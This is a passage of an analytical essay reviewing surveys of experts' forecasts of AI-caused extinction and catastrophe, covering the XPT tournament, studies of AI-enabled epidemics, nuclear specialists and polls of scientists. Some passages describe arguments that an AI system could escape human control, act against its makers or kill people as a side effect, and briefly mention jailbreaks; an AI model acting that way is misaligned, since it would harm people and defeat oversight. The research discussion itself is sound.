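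The AI experts' median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but individual forecasts were spread fairly evenly from about 0.1% to near certainty, apart from two far lower outliers. According to Mandel, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts covered a wider range than the middle half of any other group's, and AI caused more disagreement than any other threat.

The superforecasters look more united than the AI experts only because their answers bunch near zero on an ordinary scale. Two AI experts who answer 1% and 20% are 19 percentage points apart, and one answer is 20 times the other. Two superforecasters who answer 0.0001% and 0.4% are less than half a point apart, but one answer is 4,000 times the other. The highest superforecaster answer for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, and seven of the 163 participants who answered the question gave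 exactly zero. Percentage points are more useful to a minister deciding how much to spend, because the money saved or wasted depends on the size of the risk. Ratios are a better test of whether forecasters share any picture of the world, and here they show extremely wide disagreement.

The 15 generalists in existential risk agreed more closely than any other group about extinction by 2100, with answers mostly within a factor of ten or a hundred of one another. They had presumably read the same books and met at the same conferences, so they would agree whether or not they were right. But even they disagreed by many orders of magnitude about AI extinction by 2030.

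The confidence intervals reflect none of this, because they are intervals for the median. They estimate how much the median might change if the organisers drew a new group of similar people, and leave out disagreement within the group and each forecaster's own doubts. They are therefore fairly narrow. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that for extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the 95% interval was only about twice the bottom for superforecasters, three times for the specialists and five times for the generalists.

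The median can be stable even when opinions differ widely. With the answers of 88 superforecasters ranked from lowest to highest, the 95% interval for the median runs roughly from the 35th answer to the 54th, so the extreme answers don't affect it. Many people also round to the same figure, so the answers near the middle can be almost identical even if the lowest and highest differ by a factor of a billion.

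The same arithmetic gives wide intervals for the small subgroups. For about 33 specialists in other risks, the interval runs from roughly the 11th answer to the 23rd, which is still usable. But there were only 29 AI experts, and answers varied so much in both groups that the difference between 2% and 3% could easily be due to chance. For the seven biological experts, a 95% confidence interval for the median has to run from the lowest answer to the highest. The XPT therefore cannot show whether biologists worry more about AI than nuclear physicists do, and its results are too noisy to rank the disciplines.

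The participants were not a random sample of the population of interest, although even the larger intervals are calculated as if they were. Recruiting more people in the same way would only give a more precise estimate of the same unusual population's opinions.

Sceptics like to cite the finding that participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts tended to give lower risks themselves. The median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts. These lower numbers deserve extra weight if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. But the top fifth of AI experts is only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at guessing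 what other superforecasters would say, and that the two groups were about equally good at guessing what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage could come from familiarity rather than insight.

### What the two sides argued about

The teams' written reasons show why participants disagreed, or at least why those who helped write them did. Sceptics doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. They noted that earlier forecasts about AI had a poor record, and that further progress might need new breakthroughs, not just larger models. Worried participants answered that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected, and that an AI system able to improve itself could advance very suddenly.

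Participants also disagreed about the logistics of killing almost everyone. Extinction in the XPT means fewer than 5,000 survivors, and sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places where an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. They also argued that people would defend themselves. The other side listed possible means, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and observed that such an attack might only have to succeed once. Some thought an AI system could kill people as a side effect, for example by using up resources they need or by cooling the planet to suit its own machines.

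They also disagreed about whether humans would hand over control. Sceptics expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Their opponents expected the opposite, because it would be hard to refuse an AI that runs a power grid more cheaply than people do.

The logistics argument can't explain much of the gap. It applies to the last few thousand survivors and has little bearing on whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If it were the main source of disagreement, the AI experts and superforecasters should have nearly agreed about catastrophe. But the experts' median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times the superforecasters', compared with eight times for extinction.

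Timing explains more of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transforms the world to a comparable degree. Superforecasters who responded raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six. When the organisers also extended the deadline for extinction to 2200, superforecasters said 3% and AI experts 7%, a ratio of little more than two. The groups therefore seem to disagree partly about how long AI would take to kill everyone, and not only about whether it could. The comparison is rough, because the later survey did not define extinction and only 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions.

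The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 researchers and a hypothetical $50 billion among the various risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share in nearly every case. The exception was the $50 billion, which participants were to divide as if nobody else was spending anything on catastrophic risk. In the final survey, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second for that sum. A superforecaster can evidently put the chance of human extinction from AI well under 1% and still think the next researcher should work on AI risk.

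### Why so few people changed their minds

Months of argument did not bring the two sides together or even reveal who had the better case, although the organisers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

Several participants blamed the format in comments on the announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and many of the notes seemed hasty. Another participant doubted that written comments, read at different times by different people, could resolve something so complicated, and had wanted to set up calls. A third thought dropout played a part but bias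 mattered more, because experts tended to overrate the risks and superforecasters to underrate them. This participant also wondered whether strong team identities had made everyone more stubborn.

Dropout was heavy. By another commenter's reading of the results, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts left before the end. Yet the final medians for AI extinction include 29 of the 32 AI experts and 88 of the 89 superforecasters. Unless nearly all the departures came from other groups, the final figures must include forecasts from people who had left and could not have been persuaded by arguments they never read. This makes the lack of convergence less surprising but doesn't fully explain it, because the active participants hardly moved either.

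The same commenter suggested that the tournament selected for different personalities in the two groups. Superforecasters make forecasts for fun, so joining a four-month tournament is normal for them. It is a strange choice for a nuclear specialist with a job and no interest in forecasting, and those who say yes may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. Nobody has tested this on the XPT's participants. If it is right, the difference between experts and superforecasters is due more to which experts took part than to how expertise affects beliefs, and the 2% is too high as an estimate for outside scientists in general.

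Karger's team drew up four possible explanations for the disagreement, partly in response to the XPT. People may not have engaged properly with one another's arguments. They may have expected different things to happen in the next few years, or agreed about those years and differed about the more distant future. Or they may have disagreed about much broader questions than AI, such as how fragile the world is and how well governments respond to danger. The first explanation fits the participants' complaints. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller debate in 2023 between sceptical and worried participants. Karger thinks they largely understood one another's arguments by the end, but they barely converged.

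The XPT gives some support to the idea that the disagreement extends beyond AI. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high probabilities for pathogens and nuclear weapons, although the three dangers have little in common technically. A general sense that the world is fragile could explain this pattern, but so could a habit of giving higher numbers on every question. If fragility is the reason, a nuclear specialist who puts AI extinction at 0.01% may have no particular objection to arguments about AI. She may believe that societies usually notice dangers and manage to cope, and a recruiter who explains how AI systems acquire unintended goals would not have addressed that belief.

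## Biologists and biosecurity specialists on AI-enabled epidemics

Biologists know far more about epidemics than about machine learning, so they can judge the risk of someone causing an epidemic with AI's help better than they can judge most other AI catastrophes. The XPT offers little evidence on this risk because its organisers asked about AI and pathogens separately. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute studied the two together, in what it calls the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

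### The 2025 study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory biology only.

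This sample of biologists is much better than the XPT's, but it still doesn't represent the profession. People who go to workshops on AI and biosecurity presumably already think the subject is worth discussing, and the eight laboratory biologists with no biosecurity background are too few to analyse separately.

The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Participants then considered 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a stated level of ability by the first quarter of 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well people or models solve practical problems with virology experiments. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.5%, five times the baseline, and the median estimate was similar in several other scenarios.

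The superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts, whereas in the XPT they had been far less worried. The two groups may have been closer this time because answers about a single year in the near future depend less on people's general sense of how fragile the world is, though the institute also recruited different experts.

Experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. When they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. They then also assumed that AI companies would keep the most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and that major economies would require companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. With both measures, the median fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase.

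A smaller exercise produced similar numbers for a narrower event. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year (90% range from 0.01% to 1%), or 0.6% if AI passed certain capability thresholds (range from 0.1% to 3.3%). These medians were close to Righetti's own estimates of 0.15% and 1.0%, but the reviewers gave their figures while reviewing the report, so the agreement is weak evidence that they would have reached the same figures independently.

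### From one year to ten

A risk of 0.3% a year looks tiny next to forecasts that run to 2050 or 2100, but annual risks accumulate. If the chance of such an epidemic is 0.3% each year, the chance of getting through one year without one is 99.7%. The chance of getting through ten years is 0.997 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 97.0%. The ten-year risk is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.003)^10 ≈ 3.0%.

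The same formula works for the study's other medians.

| Experts' assumption | Risk in 2028 | Ten-year risk at that annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The experts forecast the risk only for 2028. The ten-year figures in the last column are calculated from those forecasts, assuming that the risk stays the same every year. If the annual risk were 0.3% for five years and 1.5% for the next five, the ten-year risk would be 8.7%.

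The 14% is not directly comparable with AI specialists' forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the LEAP experts' probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe as 2% by 2050, but LEAP's catastrophe kills at least 8,000 times as many people, so the higher figure doesn't mean that biologists are more frightened of AI. The 14% also includes epidemics that would have happened without AI. In the biologists' estimates, AI adds about 11 percentage points to a 3% baseline.

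### A threshold crossed five years early

Most experts and most superforecasters in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched that team. The institute thinks AI had probably also crossed the study's threshold for long-form questions about biological threats.

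Models have improved a great deal since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that a model called Beam scored 61% on a related test about human pathogens. According to SecureBio, a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist answering questions in their own area.

This mistake about timing affects how we should read the 0.3%. A biologist who gave both median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026, can't have given AI more than a 20% chance of doing so, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%. Her 0.3% was therefore mostly a forecast for a world with weaker AI than the one we got.

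A later survey suggests that experts did not raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% after the condition came true. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters. The institute began planning it in August 2025 at the earliest, months after o3's result. The median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. If anything, it should have been higher, because the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

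There are several possible reasons. The two surveys had different mixes of respondents, and some people in the second may not have known about o3. Others may have expected safeguards to work. But I would not be surprised if

 many had simply come to think that the test meant less than it seemed to when no machine could pass it. Whatever the reason, 1.5% is what one group of experts thought they would believe in a situation they considered unlikely. It is a poor guide to what biologists believe now.

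### What novices managed in a laboratory

The later survey centered on a trial of whether language models can help beginners do laboratory work, which is a different ability from passing a written test. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the design. Novices worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly gave half of them access to language models and the internet, and the other half only the internet.

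Before the results came out, the forecasters predicted how many novices in each group would complete the three most important tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

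The trial had 153 participants, so the results amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other. With so few, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the models. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are well out of date.

Even so, the result led some forecasters to revise their estimates. Of the 65 who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices with language models succeeded, against 5% of those without. In that case their median rose to 0.7%, so they thought a fivefold improvement in novices' success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak.

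### Do specialists know their own field best?

Virologists did worst at predicting what happens in a virology laboratory, even though it is their own field. Their largest error had little to do with AI. They thought 30% of novices would succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

The virologists appear to have been less wrong than the superforecasters about the effect of AI itself. Their median forecasts imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that language models would double it. Neither increase happened.

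The ranking of the three groups is less robust than Parry and colleagues say. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant, and the ranking held in a little over three-quarters of the samples they simulated from their data. With only 17 virologists in the survey, including a few different people could have changed the result.

Specialists also made opposite errors in the two studies. In 2025 they underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, and later they overestimated how much it would help beginners. A reader therefore can't correct their risk estimates by simply raising or lowering them. Superforecasters made both errors too, though their overestimate was smaller.

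The forecasters who predicted the trial's results most accurately had a broadly similar view of the danger to the full sample. Before seeing the results, these 15 people (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) had put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. The gap is small given that the middle half of all answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Biologists' views probably deserve more weight on narrower questions, such as which obstacles stop most people from causing an epidemic and whether a given safeguard would matter. But an estimate of the overall risk also depends on how fast AI improves, how many people want to cause mass death and how well governments respond, and biologists learn little about these from laboratory work.

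### Nuclear specialists

Nuclear specialists have also estimated the probability of a catastrophe in their field, although AI plays a small part in their estimates. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts, whose most common field of study was international relations, and 41 superforecasters. The median expert saw a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster saw a 1% chance. Spread evenly over about 20 years, the experts' 5% is roughly 0.25% a year, which is close to the biologists' 0.3% for epidemics, but the nuclear estimate is for an event with a death toll 100 times higher.

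Participants estimated the effects of six policies, including one on AI called "AI risk assessment". The median expert thought it would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. Among the experts, 78% thought it would reduce the risk, 22% thought it would make no difference, and none thought it would increase the risk.

An expert who expects a 20% reduction may well think that AI contributes at least a fifth of the nuclear risk, since assessing AI can't remove more danger than AI adds. But she may also expect governments willing to adopt such a policy to be more careful in other ways. Her forecast is indirect evidence of concern about AI and shouldn't be reported as a probability that AI causes a nuclear war.

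Other work with nuclear specialists is more qualitative. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) draws on confidential dialogues among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and warns that opaque and unreliable models could feed false information into a crisis and lead to accidental escalation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February 2026 roundtable where specialists saw considerable room for policies to reduce the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. Both concerns apply even to AI systems without goals of their own, since a confident error at a bad moment would be enough.

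### Misuse and loss of control

The same is true of the epidemic studies. A biologist can put the risk at 1.5% a year because she fears what people would do with a capable chatbot, and still think the idea of an AI system escaping human control is absurd. Another might think terrorists would be incompetent even with AI's help, but worry a great deal about systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

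The questions' wording also separates the two dangers. Parry and colleagues define a human-caused outbreak as one that begins with a deliberate or accidental release. An AI system releasing a pathogen on its own initiative would not fit that definition well. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks human-caused epidemics and misalignment incidents as separate outcomes in its 2026 project, in which language models rather than people make the forecasts. The institute's question about a global AI catastrophe requires AI to be the "proximate cause", which arguably excludes a terrorist who took advice from a chatbot. A biologist who fears only terrorists could consistently answer 1.5% to a question about epidemics and 0% to a question about AI catastrophe.

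Anyone who thinks misuse of AI could substantially raise the risk of an epidemic must think AI could become very useful for difficult scientific work. Arguments about loss of control also depend on AI becoming highly capable, but they need further premises, including that such systems would act against human wishes and that people would fail to stop them. The experts' trust in safeguards doesn't settle what they think about loss of control, because customer screening and protections against jailbreaks are mainly meant to stop people from misusing AI. Someone who trusts those measures may have no opinion on how to contain a system that is trying to get around its makers.

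The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina has expertise relevant to AI-enabled epidemics but no firm view on whether AI will wipe out humanity. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), she mentions a researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that this happens by 2030. She wonders whether the estimate is accurate, a way to hype AI companies or a distraction from other problems, and answers, "I don't know; it's probably somewhere in the middle of it all." She is only one person, but a recruiter could usefully discuss biosecurity with her without first persuading her that AI systems will escape control.

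## General polls of working scientists

Few pollsters have asked ordinary working scientists about extinction and let them answer "I don't know", as Jetelina did. General polls reach far more scientists than the tournaments and specialist surveys, and they contain many negative findings about AI. But most of them cover AI as a research tool or as a problem for science, so a scientist who expects extinction could fill in nearly all of these questionnaires the same way as one who dismisses the idea.

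### Nature's polls of 2023 and 2026

Nature surveyed about 1,600 researchers about AI in research in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Lynch (2023), in *Nature Survey of Scientists on AI and Scientists*, announced the survey as exploring what AI means for scientists' own work. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of generative AI by academic biomedical researchers* lists the survey among the first studies of how researchers were responding to and using generative AI.

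Nature published a poll in June 2026. BizPac Review's *Scientists feel super negative about AI, new poll finds* (2026) reports that about 48% of the 1,907 respondents felt negative about AI, 30% felt positive and 22% felt neutral. It also reports that 63% thought the risks of using tools such as language models to help analyse data and scientific literature outweigh the benefits. This last figure is easy to misquote, as it does not refer to the risk of a catastrophe.

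Many of the 63% who think that the risks of using tools like chatbots outweigh the benefits evidently don't find the risks serious enough to stop. A quarter of respondents used some form of AI model for research every day, 26% every week and 15% every month, for a total of 66%. Since 66% and 63% add up to 129%, at least 29% of respondents must be in both groups. (Some of them may use other kinds of model, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins.) Competition probably explains a lot of this, because almost 60% believed they would fall behind without AI. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student who works on clinical prediction models, told Nature that researchers must adopt some of the tools to keep up.

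The one hint of wider worries is that 48% of respondents felt negative about AI in general, while only 31% thought it was currently having a negative effect on science. At least 17% therefore disliked AI for some reason other than the harm it is doing to science now. They may have been thinking of unemployment, electricity use, fake videos, future damage to science or the end of the world. None of the questions that BizPac Review reports would distinguish between these reasons, and none mentions extinction, loss of control or mass casualties.

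### What publishers and AI companies ask

Times Higher Education's *One in three researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (2024) reports on a 2024 survey of more than 2,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier. The survey found that 41% felt positive about the development of AI tools, 48% had mixed feelings, 10% were unsure and 1% felt negative. Compared with Nature's 48%, that looks like a sharp fall in goodwill within two years.

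Opinion probably did become more negative, but the two polls also offered different middle answers. Elsevier's respondents could say their feelings were mixed, and nearly half did. The middle answer in Nature's results is "neutral", which poorly describes a scientist with both strong hopes and strong fears. Some such scientists may have been counted as negative.

SciPinion, a company that polls scientists online, has repeated its questions, so its polls give a better idea of how opinion has changed, though only in the early years. In its *Scientists’ Evolving Views on AI*, the share of respondents who were very optimistic about AI's potential to improve their own field fell from 26.9% in 2023 to 22.2% in 2024, while the share with strong concerns rose from 5.4% to 8.7%. The largest increase was among the somewhat optimistic, from 41.4% to 47.6%, which is evidence against SciPinion's suggestion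 that opinion may be polarizing. The combined share of optimists rose from 68.3% to 69.8%.

Toxicologists with strong concerns about AI in toxicology are presumably worried about their own field, not about catastrophic risk. SciPinion's *AI in Scientific Practice* (2026) describes a useful new question, which asks whether respondents' views come mainly from hands-on experience or from the wider discussion of AI. Hands-on experience is a decent guide to most of the subjects in these polls, because anyone who uses a chatbot for a month will learn how often it makes things up. It is a much poorer guide to whether a future system could kill millions of people, so most scientists have to rely on what they read and hear about that.

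Other publishers have focused on how researchers use AI. Wiley surveyed nearly 5,000 researchers in more than 70 countries. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* reports that 45% of the first 1,043 to respond used AI tools in their research. Researchers in China and Germany, particularly computer scientists, were the most open to using AI.

Springer Nature surveyed 3,785 doctoral students in 107 countries in May and June 2025. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) analyses five of the survey's questions, which asked how comfortable students were with using AI for different tasks. They leaned towards accepting it for tracking and summarising the literature, and against it for writing articles, analysing data and designing experiments. Students who were uncomfortable with AI designing experiments may simply think it would do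 the job badly.

AI companies also poll scientists. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. More than 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). OpenAI studied scientists on its ChatGPT plan for academics, and *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who have signed up for ChatGPT are likely to think well of it. More importantly, scientists can expect faster discovery and still fear AI. Faster discovery in virology, for example, is one of biosecurity specialists' worries.

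*Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) draws on conversations with more than 60 researchers in six countries. The "threat" in its title is to their work and careers, rather than catastrophic risk.

The people who pay for large polls of scientists mostly have no practical use for a question about AI catastrophe. A publisher deciding whether reviewers may use chatbots doesn't need a biologist's estimate of extinction risk, and a company that sells AI tools wants to know who uses them. This is a simpler explanation for the question's absence than a lack of concern among scientists.

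### Sixty-three microbiologists

Microbiologists are an obvious group to ask about mass casualties, given what the biosecurity studies found. In March 2026 the Microbiology Society, a British learned society, launched a survey of its community that asked about research, publishing, policy and regulation. Only 63 people responded. *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026) reports that 79% of them used AI in their research. It also reports that 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on that research, while 8% (five people) expected a negative one.

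Respondents also mentioned risks of adopting AI in science, mainly loss of critical thinking and writing skills, fabricated data, invented references and plagiarism, followed by data protection and the environmental impact of the tools. The Society's summary does not mention engineered pathogens, which is unsurprising because the Society asked about the adoption of AI in science rather than dangers to the public.

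Only the answers on regulation might reflect a fear of epidemics. The United Kingdom has no AI-specific law and relies on existing legislation. Among the microbiologists, 40% agreed with this approach, 33% disagreed and 27% were unsure. A respondent could disagree because she wants controls on models that can help design viruses, or clearer rules on patient data.

### Physicists and the future of science

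The American Institute of Physics (AIP), a federation of physical science societies, surveyed the largest group of physicists in summer 2026 (Owens et al.). Of the respondents, 49% put AI among the three most important issues facing science. AI ranked third, after federal funding (74%) and public trust in science (61%), and far ahead of climate change (18%).

The question asked about issues "impacting the science and engineering enterprise to you today", so these figures don't rank dangers to humanity. Among physicists, the figure for grants is four times the figure for climate change. An astronomer who expects AI to cause a catastrophe in 2050 would have to read the question quite loosely to count that as an issue for science today.

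In *Careers, Identity, and Change Across the Physical Sciences*, a summary for the AIP's website, Owens (2026) calls funding, trust and AI the respondents' "leading concerns for the future". But respondents were answering a question about today's issues, not concerns for the future. The phrase also doesn't fit everyone who chose AI, since some of them indicated in a follow-up question that they thought it could only do good.

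| Effect of AI on "our future" | US residents who chose AI (881) | Residents abroad who chose AI (142) |
|---|---|---|
| Can be beneficial | 5% | 13% |
| Can be both beneficial and detrimental | 83% | 77% |
| Can be detrimental | 12% | 10% |

"Our future" is a broader phrase than "the science and engineering enterprise", so this is the part of the survey where a physicist could most easily have had a catastrophe in mind. But a large majority answered "both", and that answer covers very different beliefs. A physicist would have to choose it if they expected AI to cure cancer but saw a 10% chance that it kills everyone, or if they just expected better telescope images and more plagiarism.

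The 12% who called AI detrimental are about 106 people, or 6% of all the US residents who answered the question about issues. They may disagree about how much harm AI could do. The AIP asked the follow-up question only of people who had chosen AI, so the 6% leaves out any physicist who thinks AI could be catastrophic but chose three other issues.

Owens and colleagues split the answers by country of residence but not by discipline, so the AIP's results can't show whether astronomers and physicists differ on AI. Of the respondents, 27% were primarily astronomers or astrophysicists, 25% physicists, 16% medical physicists and 12% educators. Owens also warns that the findings may not represent the societies' members. Respondents volunteered through a link that the societies passed on.

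### The European question about biohazards

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research in every field, came closer to asking about mass casualties. In autumn 2023 it surveyed 1,034 researchers whose ERC projects developed, used or studied AI, and 300 replied. Its report, *Use and impact of Artificial Intelligence in the scientific process* (2023), includes the full questionnaire. Half of the respondents worked in physical sciences and engineering, a category that includes computer science, so an unknown number were machine learning researchers.

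Respondents rated how likely the use of AI in science was to have each of ten harmful effects by 2030. Some 64% thought it likely or highly likely that it would "Enhance the risk of misuse (e.g. bio hazard, lethal drugs development, etc.)", and 16% didn't know. That effect ranked sixth. The top concern was intrusive and discriminatory uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, at 79%.

The 64% is the share of respondents who expected the risk to rise by any amount. A biologist who thinks AI will raise the annual chance of a deadly man-made epidemic from 0.3% to 0.31% should answer "highly likely", as should one who thinks it will rise to 5%. The examples also range widely in scale, from a biohazard that could kill millions to a lethal drug that somebody might use on one person. The answer is therefore good evidence that most of these researchers took biological and chemical misuse seriously in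 2023, but very weak evidence of how many expected a catastrophe.

The ERC is unusual in publishing some of its results by discipline. The table shows the share of each group that thought a risk was likely or highly likely.

| Risk by 2030 | Physical sciences and engineering | Life sciences | Social sciences and humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency and replicability | 70% | 66% | 76% |
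| Concentration of AI outside the EU | 65% | 51% | 62% |
| Inequalities between researchers and organisations | 64% | 56% | 82% |
| Misuse, such as biohazards or lethal drugs | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Low diversity of AI research because large companies dominate | 58% | 45% | 72% |

Social scientists and humanities scholars were the most likely to expect more misuse, although life scientists know far more about how to make a biohazard. The first group also gave the highest figures for three of the other four risks, so they may just have been more worried about AI in general. Life scientists gave the lowest figures for the other four risks, and misuse stands out from the rest of their answers more than it does for any other group. Both patterns could be noise. Only about 54 life scientists and 87 social scientists and humanities scholars took part, and a 12-point difference between groups of that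 size could easily arise by chance.

The ERC's 2023 survey also asked respondents to choose up to three risks of generative AI from a separate list. The most common choice was the spread of false information, at 62%, followed by damage to research integrity and over-reliance on the tools. The list did not include biological misuse, so these results can't show how much respondents worried about it. Nearly two-thirds of them had called an increased risk of such misuse likely elsewhere in the same questionnaire.

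Loss of control did not appear on either list. Some answers to other questions are relevant to it, because arguments about losing control generally start from AI systems that act on their own. About 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or highly unlikely that AI would carry out the whole scientific process by itself by 2030, and most expected it to be an assistant. One exception was Giulio Ruffini of the company Neuroelectrics, who predicted, when asked about the future of AI in science, that humans might become too primitive to be relevant to research and that at some later stage "AIs will become a new species". He did not present this as a danger, and the ERC did not ask whether it was one.

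### Fifty Nobel laureates

In 2017, Times Higher Education and the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, an annual conference for prizewinners, polled winners of the Nobel prizes in science, medicine and economics. They asked, "What is the biggest threat to humankind?" Of the about 235 winners alive at the time, 50 took part.

Times Higher Education's *Do great minds think alike?* (2017) reports that two of the 50 Nobel laureates surveyed named AI as a threat. One in three named environmental problems such as global warming and overpopulation, 23% named nuclear war, and 8% named pandemics or antibiotic resistance. The same share, 8%, named a loss of selflessness, honesty or a humanist perspective. Some laureates named more than one threat. The press seems to have been more interested in the two who mentioned Donald Trump than in the two who named AI. The Week's article was titled *Nobel Prize winners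 say Trump is among greatest threats to mankind*.

Even if the 50 respondents were a perfectly random sample, the share of all laureates who would have named AI could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. A laureate who named nuclear war might still have put AI extinction risk at 5%, just as a machine learning researcher who worries most about fake videos might.

A few comments are more informative than the count. One laureate mentioned "several low probability but quite existential threats to humanity", and listed pandemics, nuclear war and AI. This is the closest any response in the poll comes to giving a probability, though "low" could mean 5% or one in a million. The astrophysicist Brian Schmidt brought up loss of control when asked whether machines would replace researchers. He thought AI was more likely to assist them, but added that if humans did build an advanced intelligence, they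 could enjoy the beach while it did the work, or end up "being overrun by our new self-created masters". It's unclear how seriously he meant this.

The laureates' answers to that other question may help explain why so few named AI. Half thought it unlikely that AI and robotics would reduce the need for human researchers, and another 24% ruled it out. Several argued that machines have no imagination and can't ask new questions. Someone who believes machines will never have an original idea has a good reason not to fear that they will outwit humanity. But that reason depends on what AI can do, and the laureates were surveyed five years before ChatGPT was released.

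### Mathematicians who brought it up themselves

Young mathematicians have had to give up that reassurance faster than almost anyone. In May 2026 an AI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September AI generated a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who were preparing a survey on AI at the time, recount these events in its introduction.

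*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports the answers of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Most were pure mathematicians, and the rest included applied mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October 2026, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on 6 October. It spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth. The organisers call it an informal temperature check.

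The survey's most quoted result is that 69.9% of respondents had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The organisers also gave respondents a list of problems that the community had raised and asked which ones worried them "significantly". Respondents with differing overall views on AI in mathematics agreed most on three of these: unequal access to computing power, the strain on reviewers and AI's broader implications beyond mathematics. The third could include extinction, but also unemployment or surveillance. In another question, the organisers asked how much respondents thought about wider ethical issues when they considered using AI, and gave misinformation and military contracts as examples.

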